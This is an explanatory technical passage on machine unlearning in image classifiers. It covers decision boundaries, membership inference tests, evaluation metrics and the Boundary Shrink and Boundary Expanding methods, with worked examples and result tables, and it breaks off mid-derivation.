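# Machine unlearning by moving decision boundaries, and how it compares with matching outputs

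## Forgetting training examples, and what a decision boundary is

Machine unlearning means removing the influence of particular training examples from a trained model. Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its outputs, to fit the examples, and deleting the examples afterwards leaves the parameters unchanged. An unlearning method changes the parameters again so that the model behaves as if it had never been trained on those examples. Research on geometric approaches to unlearning deals almost entirely with image classifiers, networks that sort pictures into a fixed list of classes, and its results may not hold for language models or other systems.

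### Why forget, and why not simply retrain

The first motive came from privacy law. Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's main privacy law, gives people a right to have their personal data erased. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy regulators, issued an opinion on AI models whose developers had processed personal data unlawfully. Mondaq's *EDPB opinion on AI models and data protection compliance* says that under the opinion a regulator can order a developer to erase the affected part of a dataset or, where proportionate, the whole dataset or even the model. *Processing Personal Data in the Context of AI Models*, a commentary on the same opinion, adds that erasure may be technically complex once a model has learned from the data.

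Developers also have reasons unrelated to the law for making a model forget training data. *Boundary Unlearning* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2023) lists data that an attacker has manipulated (known as poisoning), data that are out of date, and data found after training to be wrong. In these cases nobody has asked for a deletion, but the developer wants to remove the damage the data did to the model.

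The examples to remove make up the forget set, and all the other training examples make up the retain set. The obvious way to remove the forget set's influence is to train a new model from scratch on the retain set alone. The forget set cannot have influenced this retrained model, so researchers use it as their standard. *Deep Unlearn* (Cadet, Borovykh and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 18 unlearning methods, treats the retrained model's accuracy as optimal. By this standard, an unlearned model's accuracy on the forget set can be too low as well as too high.

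Training twice on the same retain set gives two different models, because each run starts from random parameters and takes the examples in random order. *AMUN* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Sundaram and Chandrasekaran, 2025) therefore defines the goal in terms of a distribution, so that the unlearned parameters should look like a draw from those that training on the retain set could produce. Researchers cannot check this directly for a network with millions of parameters, so they compare the models' predictions and confidences instead.

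Retraining takes too much computing time to be routine, and it has to be repeated for every new request. Even with small networks on a single consumer graphics card, Chen and colleagues estimated that their own method would be 17 times faster than retraining for image classification and 19 times faster for face recognition. Retraining also requires the retain set, and Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues point out that the developer may no longer have it because of access restrictions or privacy rules.

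A developer who plans ahead can reduce the retraining by splitting the training data into shards and training a separate sub-model on each, so that a deletion means retraining only one of them. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny (2025), in the doctoral thesis *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning*, counts this among the "exact" methods, which actually remove the data. It doesn't help with a model that was trained in the ordinary way and is already deployed. For such a model the practical option is approximate unlearning, which starts from the existing parameters and adjusts them towards what retraining would have given. For deep networks there is no proof that these adjustments worked, so how one measures the result matters a good deal.

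The contents of the forget set matter as much as its size. In class unlearning, the forget set holds every example of one class. In face recognition, for example, each person is a class, so one person's deletion request covers a whole class. In random-sample unlearning, the forget set is spread over all classes, so it may include some images of cats and some of lorries while many of both remain in the training data. A model retrained without a random sample can still recognise cats, but one retrained without the class "cat" has no such class to predict. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny argues that, because of this difference, evaluations designed for random samples have overlooked weaknesses in class unlearning.

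Both settings require a comparison with unseen data, which are examples from the same distribution as the training data that were not used in training. This is usually the test set.

### Scores, boundaries and distances

For each input, a classifier computes one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score. The softmax function turns the scores $f_1, \dots, f_K$ into probabilities by dividing $e^{f_i}$, for each class $i$, by the sum of $e^{f_k}$ over all classes. The model's confidence is the probability of the predicted class.

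The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the two highest scores are equal. Between classes $i$ and $j$, Chen and colleagues write it as

$$\mathcal{B}^{(i,j)} = \{x \mid f_i(x) = f_j(x) = \max_k f_k(x)\}.$$

The last condition is needed because a tie for third place doesn't affect the prediction. The model predicts $i$ on one side of the boundary and $j$ on the other.

Two quantities describe where an example stands in relation to the decision boundary. The margin is the score of the example's own class minus the highest score of any other class. It is positive when the model classifies the example correctly and zero on the boundary. The distance to the boundary is the size of the smallest change to the input that changes the predicted class. An image is a list of pixel values, so this is ordinary straight-line distance in a space with one dimension per value (3,072 for a 32-by-32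 colour image). *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) explains that researchers use "margin" for the difference in scores, for the distance in input space, and for a distance measured among the network's internal representations. It is clearer to use the word only for scores, because the difference in scores can be large when the distance is small, and vice versa.

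For example, suppose points in the plane belong to one of two classes. The second class always scores zero, and the first scores $3x_1 + 4x_2$, so the weights are $(3, 4)$. The margin of an example from the first class is then its score. The boundary is the line $3x_1 + 4x_2 = 0$, and a point's distance from it is the score divided by the length of the weight vector, $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$. With one of the two scores fixed at zero, the softmax reduces to the logistic function $1/(1 + e^{-s})$ of the other score, $s$.

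The point $(2, 1)$ scores $6 + 4 = 10$ and lies at distance $10/5 = 2$ from the line. We can check this by moving from the point straight toward the line, in the direction opposite to the weights. The step $(-1.2, -1.6)$ has length 2 and ends at $(0.8, -0.6)$, where the score is $2.4 - 2.4 = 0$. The point $(0.4, 0.2)$ scores 2 and lies at distance 0.4. We now double the weights to $(6, 8)$.

| Weights | Point | Score | Distance | Confidence |
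|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | (2, 1) | 10 | 2 | 0.99995 |
| (3, 4) | (0.4, 0.2) | 2 | 0.4 | 0.88 |
| (6, 8) | (2, 1) | 20 | 2 | 0.999999998 |
| (6, 8) | (0.4, 0.2) | 4 | 0.4 | 0.98 |

Doubling the weights and offset doubles both the scores and the length of the weight vector, so the boundary and every point's distance from it stay the same. Yet the model's confidence in the nearer point rises from 88% to 98%. Confidence and distance rank points in the same order within one two-class linear model, but not necessarily across two models. Similarly, doubling the weights and offsets of a deep network's last layer doubles all its scores without changing any prediction. A method can therefore lower a model's confidence in the forget set without moving the boundary.

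For a linear classifier with more than two classes, there is still a formula for the distance from an example to the decision boundary. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) divides each rival class's score gap by the length of the difference between the two classes' weight vectors, and the smallest result is the distance. The nearest rival need not be the class with the second-highest score. A class that trails by 2 points with a weight difference of length 1 is 2 units away, while a class that trails by 3 points with a weight difference of length 3 is only 1 unit away.

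### Estimating the distance in a deep network

The formula works because a flat boundary has the same perpendicular direction everywhere. A deep network's boundary bends, so its nearest point could lie in any direction. Jiang, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions*, call the exact distance intractable. They approximate it by dividing the score gap by the length of the difference between the two scores' gradients, which applies the linear formula to the network's local slope. Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, proved that deciding whether any label-changing input lies within a given distance is NP-complete for a common type of network, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. This is a worst-case result, so decent estimates may still be possible for the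 networks people train in practice.

The estimates come from searching for adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly so that the model changes its prediction. DeepFool, the procedure of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, approximates the network as linear around the current image, moves to the nearest point where two classes would tie under that approximation, and repeats until the label changes. It is greedy and may miss the smallest change. But the boundary is no farther away than any adversarial example the search finds, so, as *Fairness Through Robustness* (2020) explains, the search always yields an upper bound on the distance, and a poor search makes examples look safer than they are.

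How poor the estimate is depends on the search method. On one network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, DeepFool needed changes averaging 2.3% of the image's length as a vector, whereas a cruder one-step method needed 12%. Marro and Lombardi ran seven search methods together on networks small enough for exact computation, and the best result overestimated the true distance by only 2% to 5% on average. This is reassuring about thorough searches on small networks, but it is weaker evidence about quick searches on large ones.

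### Membership inference

Distance from the decision boundary matters for privacy because it can reveal which examples a model trained on. A membership inference attack guesses from a model's behaviour whether a given example was in its training data. That information alone can do harm. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) describes a model trained on cancer patients' records, where learning that someone's record was in the data reveals that the person has cancer. Unlearning researchers also use the attack to test whether a model has forgotten. If the attack still identifies the forget set as training data, the model retains some trace of it.

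The simplest attacks use the model's confidence. Models tend to be more confident on examples they trained on, largely because of overfitting (fitting the training data more closely than the general pattern warrants), so the attacker sets a threshold and labels every example above it a member of the training set. Hiding the confidences and returning only the predicted label is a weak defence, because the attacker can still alter an input until its label changes and record how large the alteration had to be. This gives an estimate of the input's distance to the decision boundary, which the attacker uses in place of confidence, treating a large distance as a sign of membership.

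Choquette-Choo and colleagues justify substituting distance for confidence with the logistic model from the example above, where distance rises with confidence, and conjecture that the same relation holds in deep networks. Their experiments support this fairly well, since label-only attacks were about as accurate as attacks that use confidences. Label-only attacks also lost little accuracy against a defence that disguises a model's confidences but leaves its labels, and therefore its decision boundary, unchanged.

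The gap between members' and non-members' distances to the decision boundary varies a great deal. On one heavily overfitted CIFAR-10 model, Li and Zhang (2021), in *Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures*, measured a mean distance of 1.08 for training images and 0.11 for other images, a gap that makes the attack easy. *Membership inference attack with relative decision boundary distance* (2023) reports that most earlier label-only attacks fail under a stricter evaluation, because some non-members lie far from the boundary and some members lie close to it. These findings can both be right, because distance indicates membership on average, and strongly under heavy overfitting, but is poor evidence about any one image.

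### AUC and the average gap

An attack's success depends on its threshold. Researchers avoid choosing one by reporting the AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms at every threshold. This area equals the probability that the attack gives a randomly chosen member a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member. For example, if the score is distance from the decision boundary, two members might lie at 2.0 and 0.9 and two non-members at 1.2 and 0.4. The member scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 75%, compared with 50% for guessing.

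After random-sample unlearning, the natural comparison is between the forget set and the test set, since both come from the same distribution, and the attack's target score is 50%. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues obtained exactly 50.00% for networks retrained without a random tenth of CIFAR-10. The same attack on the same networks scored 64.17% at telling retained images from test images. A score well below 50% is also a failure, because if forgotten examples look less familiar than unseen ones, an attacker can still recognise them by reversing the guess.

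The usual summary figure is the average gap, which *CoUn* (2025) writes out as the mean of four absolute differences between the unlearned and the retrained model:

$$\text{average gap} = \tfrac{1}{4}\left(|FA - FA^*| + |RA - RA^*| + |TA - TA^*| + |M - M^*|\right)$$

Here $FA$, $RA$ and $TA$ are accuracy on the forget, retain and test sets, $M$ is a membership score, and a star marks the retrained model's values. *CoUn* uses error on the forget set instead of accuracy, which gives the same difference. A lower score is better, and zero means the two models match on all four measures.

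In the experiments of Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues, the retrained model's accuracies on forget, retain and test images are 94.49, 100 and 94.33, with an AUC of 50.00. A simple baseline that continues training on the retain set scores 95.16, 96.64 and 92.21, with an AUC of 52.08. The differences are 0.67, 3.36, 2.12 and 2.08, which average 2.06. Most of that gap comes from lost accuracy on retain and test images, which can't be seen from the average alone.

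The AUC alone can be much more misleading. *Learning with Unlearning* (2026) warns that a value near chance does not prove successful unlearning, and one baseline in the same experiments shows why. This baseline raises the model's error on the forget set without access to the retain set. Its AUC was almost perfect, at 49.78%, because it had ruined the network. Accuracy was about 5% on all three sets, below the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. The failure is clear from the average gap, which was 68.53.

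The fourth term varies between papers. *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning* (2026) uses an AUC, as Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues do in their main comparison. *Scalability of memorization-based machine unlearning* (2024) describes another common method, which trains a small classifier to tell retained examples from test examples and reports the share of the forget set that it classifies as "non-training". On that scale 50% has no special meaning, and even the retrained model scores below 100% because some forgotten examples closely resemble retained ones. Average gaps from two papers are comparable only if both used the same membership score.

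## What retraining does to forgotten examples

A geometric unlearning method moves the decision boundary relative to the forgotten examples, so it needs a target for how far from the boundary those examples should end up. In random-sample unlearning, the retained examples are the wrong group to take that target from. The original model trained on both groups, so both already lie at similar distances from the boundary before unlearning. A method that only made those distances equal would change nothing and leave the trace of training in place.

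### Why unseen data are the right comparison

Suppose the developer picks the forget set at random, and the test set comes from the same distribution as the training data. The retrained model trained on neither set, so a forgotten image $x_F$ and a test image $x_T$ are both fresh draws from one distribution as far as that model is concerned. Write $\theta_R$ for the retrained model's parameters and $h$ for any quantity that one can compute from a model and an image. Then

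$$h(\theta_R, x_F) \overset{d}{=} h(\theta_R, x_T),$$

where the sign means that the two sides have the same distribution. The quantity $h$ can be the confidence, the margin or the distance to the boundary. This is useful because the experiments below measure confidence and membership scores, and distance is much harder to compute. Retained images fall outside the argument, since training adjusted $\theta_R$ to fit them.

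Both assumptions can fail in practice. If the people who ask for deletion tend to have unusual photographs, the forget set is no longer a random sample, and the retrained model may do worse on it than on the test set. A fair comparison would then use unseen photographs of the same unusual kind.

*FaLW* (2026), which deals with datasets where some classes have many more examples than others, compares forgotten examples only with unseen examples of the same class. It models the probabilities that a network gives to unseen examples of a class as a bell curve. A forgotten example starts far above the middle of its class's curve, and unlearning should stop once the example reaches the region where unseen examples are common. Suppose unseen cats get an average probability of 0.75 with a standard deviation of 0.10, and unseen lorries get 0.95 with a standard deviation of 0.02. A probability of 0.95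 is then two standard deviations above average for a forgotten cat but typical for a forgotten lorry. The bell curve is a rough fit, because probabilities cannot exceed 1 and tend to cluster just below it.

The target is also a distribution rather than a single value, because some unseen images are easy and lie far from the boundary. A method that pushed every forgotten image to the average confidence of unseen images would match the mean, but the forgotten images would be recognisable because their confidences would vary too little.

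### Confidence before and after retraining

*PeriUn* (Yoo, Han and colleagues, 2026) compares original and retrained models in four setups, using three random forget sets of 3,000 images and three random initialisations. The datasets are CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and TinyImageNet (200 classes), and the models are ResNets and a VGG16, which are standard image-classification networks. For each model, *PeriUn* plots the distribution of confidence on the forget, retain and test sets.

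In the original models, the curves for forgotten and retained images lie together at high confidence, and the curve for test images lies lower. In the retrained models, the forgotten images have left the retained ones and their curve overlaps that of the test images. Accuracy, in percent, follows the same pattern:

| Dataset and network | Original: training set | Original: test set | Retrained: forget set | Retrained: retain set | Retrained: test set |
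|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 99.46 | 92.31 | 92.55 | 99.55 | 92.13 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 99.97 | 76.32 | 76.15 | 99.97 | 76.01 |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet-18 | 99.98 | 65.19 | 64.21 | 99.98 | 64.49 |
| TinyImageNet, VGG16 | 99.98 | 60.40 | 59.90 | 99.98 | 60.28 |

After retraining, accuracy on forgotten and test images differs by less than half a point in every setup. Accuracy on forgotten and retained images differs by 7 points on CIFAR-10 and by 40 points on TinyImageNet with VGG16.

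How many predictions an unlearning method should change therefore depends on how well the network generalises. On CIFAR-10, the retrained model still classifies more than nine in ten forgotten images correctly, so most of them should stay on the correct side of the decision boundary. On TinyImageNet with VGG16, about four in ten should end up on the wrong side. The images that change are mostly those the original model classified with low confidence. In all four setups, a method that drives accuracy on the forget set towards zero changes more predictions than retraining does.

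These accuracies also show how well an attacker could identify training images by seeing only whether each prediction is correct. If the attacker labels every correctly classified image a member of the training set, there are only two possible scores, so the AUC is 50% plus half the difference in accuracy between the groups. The AUC for telling retained images from forgotten ones is 53.5% on CIFAR-10, and 70.0% on TinyImageNet with VGG16.

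Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues made the same comparison in *AMUN*, using ResNet-18 networks retrained on CIFAR-10 without a random 10% or 50% of the images. They plotted histograms of $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct class. This scale spreads out probabilities near 1 (0.99 becomes 4.6 and 0.9999 becomes 9.2) and makes the histograms look more like bell curves. The curves they fitted to forgotten and test images coincide for both forget set sizes, while retained images have visibly higher confidence.

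This scale has a close link to the margin. Putting the softmax formula into $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ for an example of class $y$ gives

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = f_y - \log\sum_{k \neq y} e^{f_k}.$$

The last term is between 0 and $\log(K-1)$ above the highest rival score, where $K$ is the number of classes. With ten classes, the result is therefore at most 2.2 below the margin. So forgotten and test images overlap in a quantity very near the margin, although this quantity is a difference in scores and not a distance in input space.

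### What a membership attack finds

A membership inference attack is a stricter check than comparing histograms, because two histograms can overlap even when a better test would separate the groups. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues used RMIA, a recent attack that compares a network's confidence in an image with that of reference networks. They trained 128 reference networks, with each image in the training data of exactly half. The comparison corrects for images that any network would classify with high confidence.

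With a tenth of CIFAR-10 removed, this attack had an AUC of 50.00% in distinguishing forgotten images from unseen ones and 64.17% in distinguishing retained images from unseen ones. With half removed, the AUCs were 50.01% and 69.05%. The attack can therefore detect training in these networks, but it finds no sign that they were trained on the forgotten images.

An AUC of 64.17% still leaves a lot of overlap, since a random unseen image gets the higher score in more than a third of pairs. The rise to 69.05% probably comes from overfitting, because with half the data gone, test accuracy fell from 94.33% to 91.85% while accuracy on retained images stayed at 100%.

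Forgotten examples can go on resembling retained ones after unlearning, as happened with the baseline that raises the model's error on the forget set. When the researchers used this baseline to remove half of CIFAR-10, with the retain set available, the resulting network correctly classified 100% of both the forgotten and the retained images. The attack distinguished forgotten images from unseen ones with an AUC of 63.39%, so the forgotten images still resembled training data.

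In a test with five successive deletion requests, the same researchers combined both comparisons into one score. They took the AUC for retained against forgotten images and subtracted the AUC for forgotten against unseen images, treating a higher result as better. In a model retrained without a tenth of the data, forgotten images behave like unseen ones, so the score should be about $64 - 50 = 14$ points. In a model that has forgotten nothing, the two AUCs are swapped and the score is negative. The score correctly ranks the retrained model above this one, but other models can score higher than the retrained model. If a method made forgotten images look less familiar than unseen ones, the first AUC would rise and the second would fall below 50%, so the method would get a better score for overshooting. Distance from the retrained model's score would be a safer measure.

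### When the forget set is a whole class

In class unlearning, the test set as a whole is no longer a suitable comparison. Chen and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 that correctly classified 99.92% of one class's training images and 81.20% of its test images. After retraining without that class, both figures were zero, while test accuracy on the other nine classes was 85.74%. Every image of the forgotten class, whether from the training set or unseen, now has a negative margin. The argument from random sampling still applies within the class, so forgotten training images should resemble unseen images of their own class, but not necessarily those of the remaining classes.

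If a whole class is forgotten and the test images come only from the remaining classes, the retrained model may well be less confident on forgotten images than on test images. The membership AUC can then fall below 50%, even though retraining has removed the class completely. In that case, the target for an unlearned model is the retrained model's AUC rather than 50%.

In Chen and colleagues' plot of the retrained network, images of each remaining class form a cluster. The forgotten images are spread over these clusters, mostly at their borders. The researchers took this to mean that the retrained model assigns the forgotten images to other classes with little certainty, and they based their unlearning methods on that interpretation.

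The entropy of the model's output on the forgotten class rose clearly after retraining. Entropy, $-\sum_k p_k \log p_k$, is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when all classes are equally likely. Its rise is better evidence of low confidence than the picture, because it is calculated from the model's actual probabilities.

A later experiment gives less direct evidence for the same conclusion. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) found that when networks assigned test images of a forgotten class to one of the remaining classes, their average confidence was substantially lower than for correctly classified images from those classes. These networks had gone through approximate unlearning, not retraining, so the low confidence could be an effect of the unlearning method.

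*Unlearning Isn't Forgetting* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Wang and Sundaram, 2025) shows a different pattern in its plot of a ResNet-18 retrained on CIFAR-10 without the class "automobile". The automobiles have merged with the trucks, the class to which the retrained model assigns most of them, instead of scattering along the edges of many clusters. Both plots may be accurate, since a class with one close relative could merge with it, while a class that resembles several others a little could spread among them. But the merged clusters are a reason not to assume that a forgotten class always ends up at a border.

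Plots like these are poor evidence of how far an image lies from the decision boundary. A ResNet-18 represents each image by 512 numbers just before its final layer, and the plot has to reduce them to two. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Wang and Sundaram used t-SNE, which is designed to keep near neighbours close together but not to preserve the distances between clusters or the clusters' sizes and densities. The plots are decent evidence of which images the network represents similarly and whether a class still has its own cluster.

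For example, suppose three numbers describe each image, the boundary is the plane where the third number is zero, and the plot shows only the first two. An image on the boundary and an image 10 units away from it can appear at the same point. T-SNE is more sophisticated than dropping a coordinate, but it also has to fit 512 numbers into two, so the edge of a cluster in the plot need not be near a boundary in the network. Even an exact distance between two images, measured using all 512 numbers, would not be their distance in input space.

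### Networks in which the three groups come together

There is one kind of network in which forgotten, retained and unseen examples look much alike after random-sample unlearning. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks with a limit on how far any layer can stretch the difference between two inputs. The aim is a small Lipschitz constant, the number $L$ for which

$$\|f(x) - f(x')\| \le L\,\|x - x'\|$$

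holds for all pairs of inputs. A small $L$ means that the scores change slowly as the image changes.

With such a limit, the margin gives a minimum distance to the boundary. If the vector of scores has Lipschitz constant $L$, the difference between any two scores changes by at most $\sqrt{2}L$ per unit of movement. The margin $m$ of a correctly classified image falls to zero at the boundary, so the image is at least $m/(\sqrt{2}L)$ away from it. With $L = 1$, a margin of 2.8 guarantees a distance of about 2. An ordinary network may have an enormous $L$, which makes the guaranteed distance very small.

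The smooth networks revealed much less to an attacker. The table compares retrained models of both kinds, in percent. The comparison images in its fourth column are unseen images for ordinary networks and forgotten images for smooth ones, which makes little difference because the attack can't tell unseen images from forgotten ones.

| Network | Share removed | AUC, forgotten against unseen | AUC, retained against the comparison group | Test accuracy |
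|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10 | 50.00 | 64.17 | 94.33 |
| Smooth | 10 | 49.95 | 54.08 | 89.01 |
| Ordinary | 50 | 50.01 | 69.05 | 91.85 |
| Smooth | 50 | 50.19 | 55.61 | 85.76 |

On retained images, the attack's advantage over guessing shrinks to less than a third of its former size, probably because a smooth network cannot bend its boundary sharply around individual training images and so overfits less. Test accuracy also falls by 5 to 6 points.

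Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues also report that, for more than 97% of images, adversarial examples lay farther from their originals in the smooth network than in the ordinary one. An example's distance to the boundary therefore indicates that it was used in training only if it is larger than the distances for unseen examples in the same network.

Robustness to adversarial examples does not always have this effect. The researchers also used adversarial training, which teaches a network to keep its prediction when someone alters the image slightly. After retraining without a tenth of CIFAR-10, these networks classified 94.22% of retained images correctly, compared with 82.33% of forgotten images and 81.72% of test images. An attack that checks only whether a prediction is correct would distinguish retained from forgotten images with an AUC of about 56%, already higher than the full attack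 achieved on the smooth networks retrained without the same share of the data.

For the smooth networks, matching forgotten examples to retained ones would do little harm, because both groups are already close to unseen data. This also makes these networks an easy test for an unlearning method. If the AUC for retained images is only 4 to 6 points above chance, an AUC near 50% on the forget set is weak evidence that the method removed anything.

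## Moving the boundary to remove a whole class: Boundary Shrink and Boundary Expanding

A network retrained without a whole class has to assign every image of that class to one of the others. A geometric method should therefore move the forgotten class's boundaries so that all its images fall in other classes, and leave the boundaries between the remaining classes where they are. Chen and colleagues proposed two ways of doing this in 2023, Boundary Shrink and Boundary Expanding.

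Several earlier methods tried to find and overwrite the parameters that carried the forgotten data's influence. One, Fisher Forgetting, adds noise to the parameters in amounts calculated from the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly each parameter affects the model's outputs. The calculation is slow because a deep network has millions of parameters. The method is also imprecise, because nobody can tell exactly which parameters carry the influence of which data, and the noise lowers accuracy on the retained classes too. When Chen and colleagues ran Fisher Forgetting on CIFAR-10, it took about 2,700 seconds. It reduced accuracy to 1.80% on the forgotten class, but also to 61.62% on the retained training images.

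They proposed to work from the decision space instead, the way the network divides inputs among classes. Both of their methods still change the parameters through ordinary fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), but the researchers decide only where each forgotten image should go and let training find the parameters. Guided by their plot of the retrained network, they wanted the images to end up near the borders of other classes, where the network's low confidence should hide them from a membership attack.

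### Boundary Shrink

Boundary Shrink looks for a neighbouring class for each image to be forgotten. The simplest way to push these images out of their class is to fine-tune the network on them with random wrong labels, but this also pulls the boundaries of the remaining classes in random directions. It also doesn't match how a network retrained without the images behaves, since that network doesn't assign them to classes at random.

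It first alters the image $x$, whose correct label is $y$, with a single step:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(x, y, w_0)\right)$$

Here $w_0$ is the original parameters and $\mathcal{L}$ is the training loss, usually the cross-entropy $-\log p_y$. The gradient has one entry per pixel value, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as that value increases. The sign function keeps only whether each entry is positive or negative, so every pixel value moves by exactly $\epsilon$. This is useful for training images because when the network is almost certain of the label, the gradient is tiny, and a step proportional to it would barely change the image.

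The original network then classifies the altered image, and its answer becomes the "nearest but incorrect" label:

$$y_{nbi} = \arg\max_k f_k(x'; w_0)$$

Finally, the method discards the altered image and fine-tunes the network on the unaltered one with the new label:

$$w' = \arg\min_w \sum_{x \in D_f} \mathcal{L}(x, y_{nbi}, w)$$

The sum is over the forget set $D_f$. Training starts from $w_0$ and stops after a few epochs (passes over the data). The procedure uses no retained images.

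People who design adversarial examples usually want an alteration too small to see. Boundary Shrink needs only a label from the altered image, so Chen and colleagues save time by taking a single step with a relatively large $\epsilon$. For a 32-by-32 colour image, the step has length $\epsilon\sqrt{3072}$, or about $55\epsilon$.

The size of the step can change the label. Suppose that, along the direction of the step, the network predicts "cat" up to distance 1, "dog" from 1 to 3 and "truck" beyond 3. A step of length 2 gives "dog", the neighbouring class, but a step of length 4 gives "truck". A step of length 0.5 gives "cat", so fine-tuning would reinforce the label that the network should forget. The formulas don't rule this out, which may be another reason to use a large $\epsilon$.

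The direction of the step is also only a guess at the nearest boundary. With cross-entropy loss, the gradient is

$$\nabla_x \mathcal{L} = \sum_{k \neq y} p_k \left(\nabla_x f_k - \nabla_x f_y\right),$$

so the most probable rival classes contribute most. As the linear case showed, the rival with the highest score need not have the nearest boundary.

### Boundary Expanding

Boundary Expanding avoids the search. It adds one output neuron to the network's last layer, for a "shadow" class that has no images of its own, and fine-tunes the network on the forget set with every image labelled as the shadow class:

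$$w' = \arg\min_w \sum_{x \in D_f} \mathcal{L}(x, y_{shadow}, w)$$

The method then deletes the extra neuron, so the network must again assign the forgotten images to ordinary classes. By then, training has lowered the score of their own class. For an ordinary class $k$, the derivative of the loss with respect to the score $f_k$ is the class's current probability $p_k$, so training pushes each score down in proportion to that probability. If the network recognises a cat with 99% confidence, most of the downward push falls on the "cat" score.

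For example, suppose that after fine-tuning a picture of a cat has the scores cat 1, dog 2, truck 0.5 and shadow 8. The shadow class has 99.6% of the probability. Without the shadow neuron, the softmax divides $e^1 = 2.72$, $e^2 = 7.39$ and $e^{0.5} = 1.65$ by their sum, 11.76:

| Class | Score | Probability with the shadow class | Probability after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 0.001 | 0.23 |
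| Dog | 2 | 0.002 | 0.63 |
| Truck | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.14 |
| Shadow | 8 | 0.996 | – |

The network now classifies the cat as a dog, with modest confidence. Chen and colleagues hoped that an attacker would likewise see only low-confidence outputs for the forgotten images. They also expected little damage to the remaining classes, because the method never trains the network to assign forgotten images to them.

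However, the training loss hardly depends on the scores that remain after the shadow class is deleted. If the cat score were 3 instead of 1, the shadow class would still have 99% of the probability, but deleting it would return the image to "cat" with 69% confidence. With scores of 6 for the dog and 12 for the shadow, the shadow would again have over 99%, but deleting it would leave "dog" with 99% confidence. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether the final model misclassifies the forgotten images, and how confidently.

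### The original experiments

Chen and colleagues trained an All-CNN, a network made entirely of convolutional layers, on CIFAR-10 for 30 epochs. They also fine-tuned a ResNet-50 to recognise ten celebrities from VGGFace2, a collection of face photographs. They then removed one class from each network, running the unlearning for ten epochs with a learning rate (the size of the training steps) of 0.00001.

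The table gives accuracy in percent. The forget and retain columns cover training images, and the test columns cover unseen images of the remaining nine classes.

| Method | CIFAR-10: forget | CIFAR-10: retain | CIFAR-10: test | Faces: forget | Faces: retain | Faces: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 99.92 | 99.97 | 84.83 | 98.57 | 99.94 | 98.87 |
| Retraining | 0.00 | 100.00 | 85.74 | 0.00 | 100.00 | 99.06 |
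| Further training on the retain set | 0.22 | 100.00 | 86.50 | 0.00 | 99.52 | 99.96 |
| Raising the error on the forget set | 7.84 | 97.16 | 80.42 | 2.85 | 96.57 | 99.58 |
| Random labels | 10.40 | 98.49 | 81.81 | 4.29 | 98.89 | 95.14 |
| Boundary Shrink | 5.94 | 99.24 | 83.13 | 1.54 | 98.57 | 99.72 |
| Boundary Expanding | 8.96 | 98.03 | 81.07 | 4.22 | 98.20 | 97.12 |

The last four methods in the table can be compared fairly because they all train only on the forget set. On CIFAR-10, Boundary Shrink is the closest of the four to retraining in every column. On faces, it forgets the most, but the random-label method keeps slightly more accuracy on the retained training images. That method also loses far more accuracy on the test images.

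Boundary Expanding does less well. On CIFAR-10, it leaves the model more accurate on the forgotten class than raising the error does, and it lowers accuracy on the remaining classes more than random labels do. The differences are only a percentage point or two and come from a single forgotten class, so they could easily change with another class. Still, the accuracies alone give no strong reason to prefer Boundary Expanding to the simple baselines.

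A network can also retain information about the forgotten class even when its accuracy on that class is low. In *Source-Free Class Relearning*, Boundary Shrink reduced accuracy on various classes to between 0% and 10%, but a simple classifier trained on the network's internal representations still recognised 36% to 78% of the images from those classes.

Chen and colleagues tested privacy with a simple membership inference attack based on the model's outputs. They considered an attack success rate close to the retrained network's best, since a very high or very low rate would reveal which images had been forgotten. Both boundary methods came close to the retrained network's rate on both datasets, and Boundary Shrink came closer. Further training on the retain set left the attack success rate fairly high, even though its accuracies matched retraining almost perfectly. The boundary methods'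 results are encouraging, but a stronger attack could find differences that this one missed.

For the faces, the researchers also mapped which parts of a picture most affected each network's output. These parts lay outside the face after retraining and after Boundary Shrink, and mostly outside it after Boundary Expanding. The researchers concluded that the outputs hold hardly any information about the forgotten person. The maps can't show this, because they indicate where in the picture the evidence came from, not how much of it remains.

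The case for speed is clearer:

| Speed-up over retraining | CIFAR-10 | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary Shrink | 4.8 times | 11.7 times |
| Boundary Expanding | 29.7 times | 26.6 times |

The researchers' overall speed-ups of 17 and 19 times match the two methods' averages. They attribute Boundary Shrink's extra time to its search for labels, which makes it six times slower than Boundary Expanding on CIFAR-10. This gap is surprisingly large, since one gradient step per image should take about as long as one more epoch.

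In slides accompanying the paper, Chen and colleagues added that Boundary Shrink can remove a whole class even when it trains on only some of the class's images. They also suggested that running Boundary Expanding before Boundary Shrink may be the best combination.

### Why low confidence depends on stopping early

Boundary Shrink's privacy argument requires the forgotten images to stay near the new boundary, but its training objective has no term that keeps them there. Suppose only two classes matter, and let $s$ be the score for "dog" minus the score for "cat". Training a cat image on the label "dog" minimises

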